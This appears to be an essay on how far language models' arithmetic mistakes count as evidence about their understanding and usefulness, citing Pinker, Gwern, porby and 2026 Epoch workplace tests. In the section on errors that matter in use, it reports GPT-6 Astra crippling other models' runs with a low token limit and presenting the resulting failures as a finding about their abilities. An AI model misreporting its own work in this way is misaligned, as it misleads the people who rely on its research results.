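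This is a good defence of the tests, but it limits what they can show. A wrong sum may be evidence about whether GPT-3 works like a mind, but it is not by itself evidence that the next model will get the sum wrong. Pinker did connect the two, because a model that fails a task may lack some mechanism that people have, and he doubted that scaling would remove the blunders. But he added that even if it did, that would not show that human language works like a GPT. Research on addition supports him on this point. Models now get 36 + 59 right by combining a rough estimate with a rule about last digits, then describe the method taught in school. Examining how a model adds is therefore more useful for Pinker's question than checking whether its answers are right.

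The blogger nostalgebraist doubted the value of forecasting trivial failures. In *gpt-4 prediction*, written shortly before GPT-4 came out, nostalgebraist describes being tempted to enter "Morse code" in the LessWrong thread on unimpressive things GPT-4 would be unable to do. This looked like a safe guess because no GPT model had managed it. But nostalgebraist then wondered "what is at stake in it, anyway?", reasoning that nothing would follow about GPT-4 or the person who made the guess, whether it was right or wrong.

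Language models acquire abilities in an order that nobody understands, so forecasting that a model will fail at one small task is mostly guesswork. GPT-3, for example, needed more scale to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to translate skillfully between many pairs of languages. Whether a model "has" an ability also depends on which task a tester picks and on irrelevant details of phrasing.

That seems right about Morse code, but not about every forecast of failure. The outcome matters when the forecast follows from a theory that the model's success would count against. Bender and Koller's remark about "any pure LM" was a forecast of this kind, although their thesis turned out not to need it. The suggestion that transformers have a built-in limit at multiplication was another, so people learned something when small networks multiplied nine- and fifteen-digit numbers directly.

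Nostalgebraist made a more consequential prediction, that GPT-4 would see much the same kind and amount of use as earlier OpenAI products for at least a year. In a note at the end, Nostalgebraist proposed checking this against OpenAI's forecast of dramatic revenue growth, since exactly one of the two would come true. OpenAI's forecast did, which means that a writer with an unusually good grasp of what these models could and couldn't do had misjudged how useful the next one would be.

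### What a failure is evidence of

Machines fail in strange ways that people don't. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) asked how to tell whether such a failure reflects a deep difference in capacity or is only superficial. Psychologists face the same problem with children, since a child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because she did not follow the wording of the question.

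Gwern Branwen turned this into a rule for people trying out GPT-3: a prompt can show the presence of knowledge in a model, but not its absence. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) holds that one success does not establish a capacity either. How much a success proves depends on how easily luck or memory could have produced it, so a correct 25-digit product proves much more than choosing 9.9 over 9.11 as the larger number.

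Gwern's rule is too strong if it means that failures never count. Suppose a tester starts out thinking it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. Suppose too that a model without the ability always fails, while a model with it succeeds on a given prompt with probability q. If n different prompts all fail, the chance that the model has the ability is

(1 − q)<sup>n</sup> / [1 + (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>].

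| Chance that a prompt brings out the ability (q) | After one failure | After ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 37% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9% | almost 0% |

A few failures are strong evidence that a model lacks an ability if prompts usually elicit that ability when it is present, but even ten are weak evidence if prompts rarely do. Much of the dispute over GPT-2 and GPT-3 was about this probability, q. Critics treated it as close to one, defenders treated it as close to zero, and hardly anyone measured it. The calculation also assumes that prompts fail independently. Ten prompts that all require a direct answer share a flaw, so they should count as little more than one.

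Defenders of AI models can point out that people struggle with multiplication too. Alexander noted that his own brain is in some sense a supercomputer, yet he has trouble multiplying three-digit numbers in his head. No one concludes from this that he doesn't understand multiplication, because he can do it with a pencil. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right when answering directly, which would be a remarkable score for a person doing them mentally.

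The comparison with human mental arithmetic excuses wrong direct answers, but it is a much weaker excuse for errors a model makes when it writes out its steps. GPT-4 got only 3% of seven-digit products right when it wrote out its steps, and a patient adult with pencil and paper would do far better. These failures should count for more in the debate about understanding than all the wrong direct answers combined, though they have received less publicity.

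Millière and Rathkopf suspect a bias in how researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence. When researchers test language models, they use it almost entirely to explain away good scores and hardly ever to excuse bad ones. In one of Millière and Rathkopf's examples, an early study found that people handled sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses better than models did. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

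They describe a second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a model's method because people don't use it. This bias could easily lead people to dismiss a model that adds by rotating numbers around a helix. Their test is whether the method is general. That standard is fair, but the shortcuts models use for two-digit sums may well not meet it.

Claims about human performance need checking too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Alexander tried a crude remedy by putting Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is a very small sample, but most of the studies that called a model's mistakes inhuman did not test any humans.

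### Does weak arithmetic predict weakness elsewhere?

A writer known as porby made the boldest case that it doesn't, in a 2022 forum post explaining why they expected human-level AI by about 2030. Porby first grants the critics' point that GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation each time it runs, so no amount of retraining will let it do every division of large numbers in a single run. One might expect a system with this limit to be bad at most tasks that seem to require thought.

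Porby gives the example of checking whether a string of brackets balances, another task that GPT-3 might be expected to fail. In one dialogue, GPT-3 wrote the lines of a character who couldn't balance brackets, which made it seem unable to do so itself, but it then wrote the other speaker's lines correcting the mistake. It also wrote working code. Porby asked whether the kind of intelligence people care about could be "algorithmically simpler than integer division", but didn't think this could be literally true, since an intelligent agent can learn to divide. Even so, a system that can't learn to divide can evidently do much of what passes for intelligence.

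Porby attributed the limit to large numbers requiring too many internal steps. That explanation needs correcting, at least for multiplication, where the proofs by Feng and colleagues show that the obstacle is the model's width and numerical precision. Both are fixed in GPT-3, so it must still fail once the numbers are long enough, and the rest of porby's argument holds.

Porby also expected the limit to matter less over time, since a model that learns to work in small written steps is no longer confined to a single run. Reasoning models did this about two years later. Porby also suggested the reverse thought experiment, in which you keep your own mind but gain a calculator's ability to multiply. You would be better at multiplying, but there is no obvious reason why anything else about you would change.

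Across successive models from the same company, arithmetic and other abilities have mostly improved together, so a model that adds badly is probably old or small and weak in other ways. This pattern doesn't hold when someone trains a model specifically for arithmetic. A network trained for a day on one graphics card could add hundred-digit numbers but couldn't write a sentence. Within a single model, a low arithmetic score is weak evidence of how good its other abilities are, as the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 shows.

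Weak arithmetic can, however, lower scores on tests meant to measure other abilities. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, in which ABC changes to ABE and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. Language models matched or beat the average person at these. When other researchers shuffled the alphabet, the models did worse, and the researchers concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. The original research team replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models couldn't do reliably without running a program. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet. If the original team is right, the models did worse on the analogy test because they miscounted. Similarly, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost marks for reasoning on altered word problems because it got the arithmetic wrong.

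### Errors that matter in use

None of this answers the practical complaint that a system that can make a strange mistake in a simple task may make strange mistakes in important ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested this by giving six models eleven tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The graders used the standards that apply to employees.

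In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the points may have come from the easier requirements and a manager would have rejected or sent back every output. The models were better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement.

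While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Although GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 physics calculations right, it treated a flaw in the test as a missing ability, much as people had been doing since GPT-2.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. If a gap that large can fail to show up in a broad index, an addition score is unlikely to reveal it.

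The scores are rising nonetheless. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Fable 5.1 had a few weeks earlier, assuming the tasks and grading stayed the same. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time. That is sensible for a research group that wants to know what is left to automate, but it means that the test, like the public argument, leaves out tasks that models have learned to do and keeps those they still fail.

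Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reached a compatible judgement about Claude Mythos 5.2. It called the model a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

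If the chasm is real, arithmetic is on the side that gives critics weaker evidence. Sums are very easy to verify, so developers can generate unlimited problems, reward the right answers and train the errors away. A model's arithmetic could become flawless while its research stayed poor. In 2026, the Epoch tasks are much better evidence that these systems are unreliable than mistakes about the letters in "seventeen".

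Simple errors still matter to the people who run into them, partly because they are hard to anticipate. An employer can usually assume that an accountant who knows calculus can also count, but it isn't safe to assume the same of a language model. Arithmetic errors are easy to avoid, since a program can do the calculation. There is no such program for telling a research finding from a setup error, and at Epoch people had to notice the difference.
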